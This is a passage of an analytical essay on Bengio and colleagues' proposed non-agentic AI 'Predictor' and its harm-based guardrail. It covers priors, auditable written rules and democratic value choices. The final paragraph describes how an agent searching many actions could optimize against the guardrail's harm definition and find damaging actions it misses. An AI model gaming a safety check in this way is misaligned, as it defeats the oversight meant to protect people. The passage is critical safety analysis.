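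The data and the starting probabilities (the prior) can matter as well. Contextualization helps with crime statistics because it treats an arrest record as showing only that the police arrested someone, not that he broke the law. But suppose arrests are twice as common in one neighbourhood as in another. Either twice as much crime or twice as much policing would explain this, and if nothing else in the data separates the two explanations, the answer depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues want a neutral prior that favours short descriptions of the world. That preference is epistemic, but the neighbourhood's residents would be the ones harmed if it led to the wrong explanation.

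Moving these choices into written rules relocates the value judgments, which is compatible with the separation claim because that claim only requires that people make them. Auditors can read and object to a rule such as "prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm", which they can't do with a preference encoded in a network's weights. In this respect the design supports the component version as well as the motive version. The support is incomplete because both terms of the safety bound depend on H, and training has to give enough weight to questions about H. A hospital could change its guardrail's threshold at any time, but if it redefined harm, it would have to check that the safety argument still held and might have to retrain the Predictor.

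The division of labour between prediction and value judgment is less secure. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that society should decide what is right and wrong, ideally democratically. That would give the public a say, but a patient willing to accept more risk than the rules allow still couldn't get an answer to her question.

Building agents would also make the definition of harm much harder to write. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and that theirs doesn't need to be that robust because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. But an agent that searches thousands of actions for one that passes the guardrail would be optimizing against the definition, and might find an action that does damage its designers didn't think to include in H.
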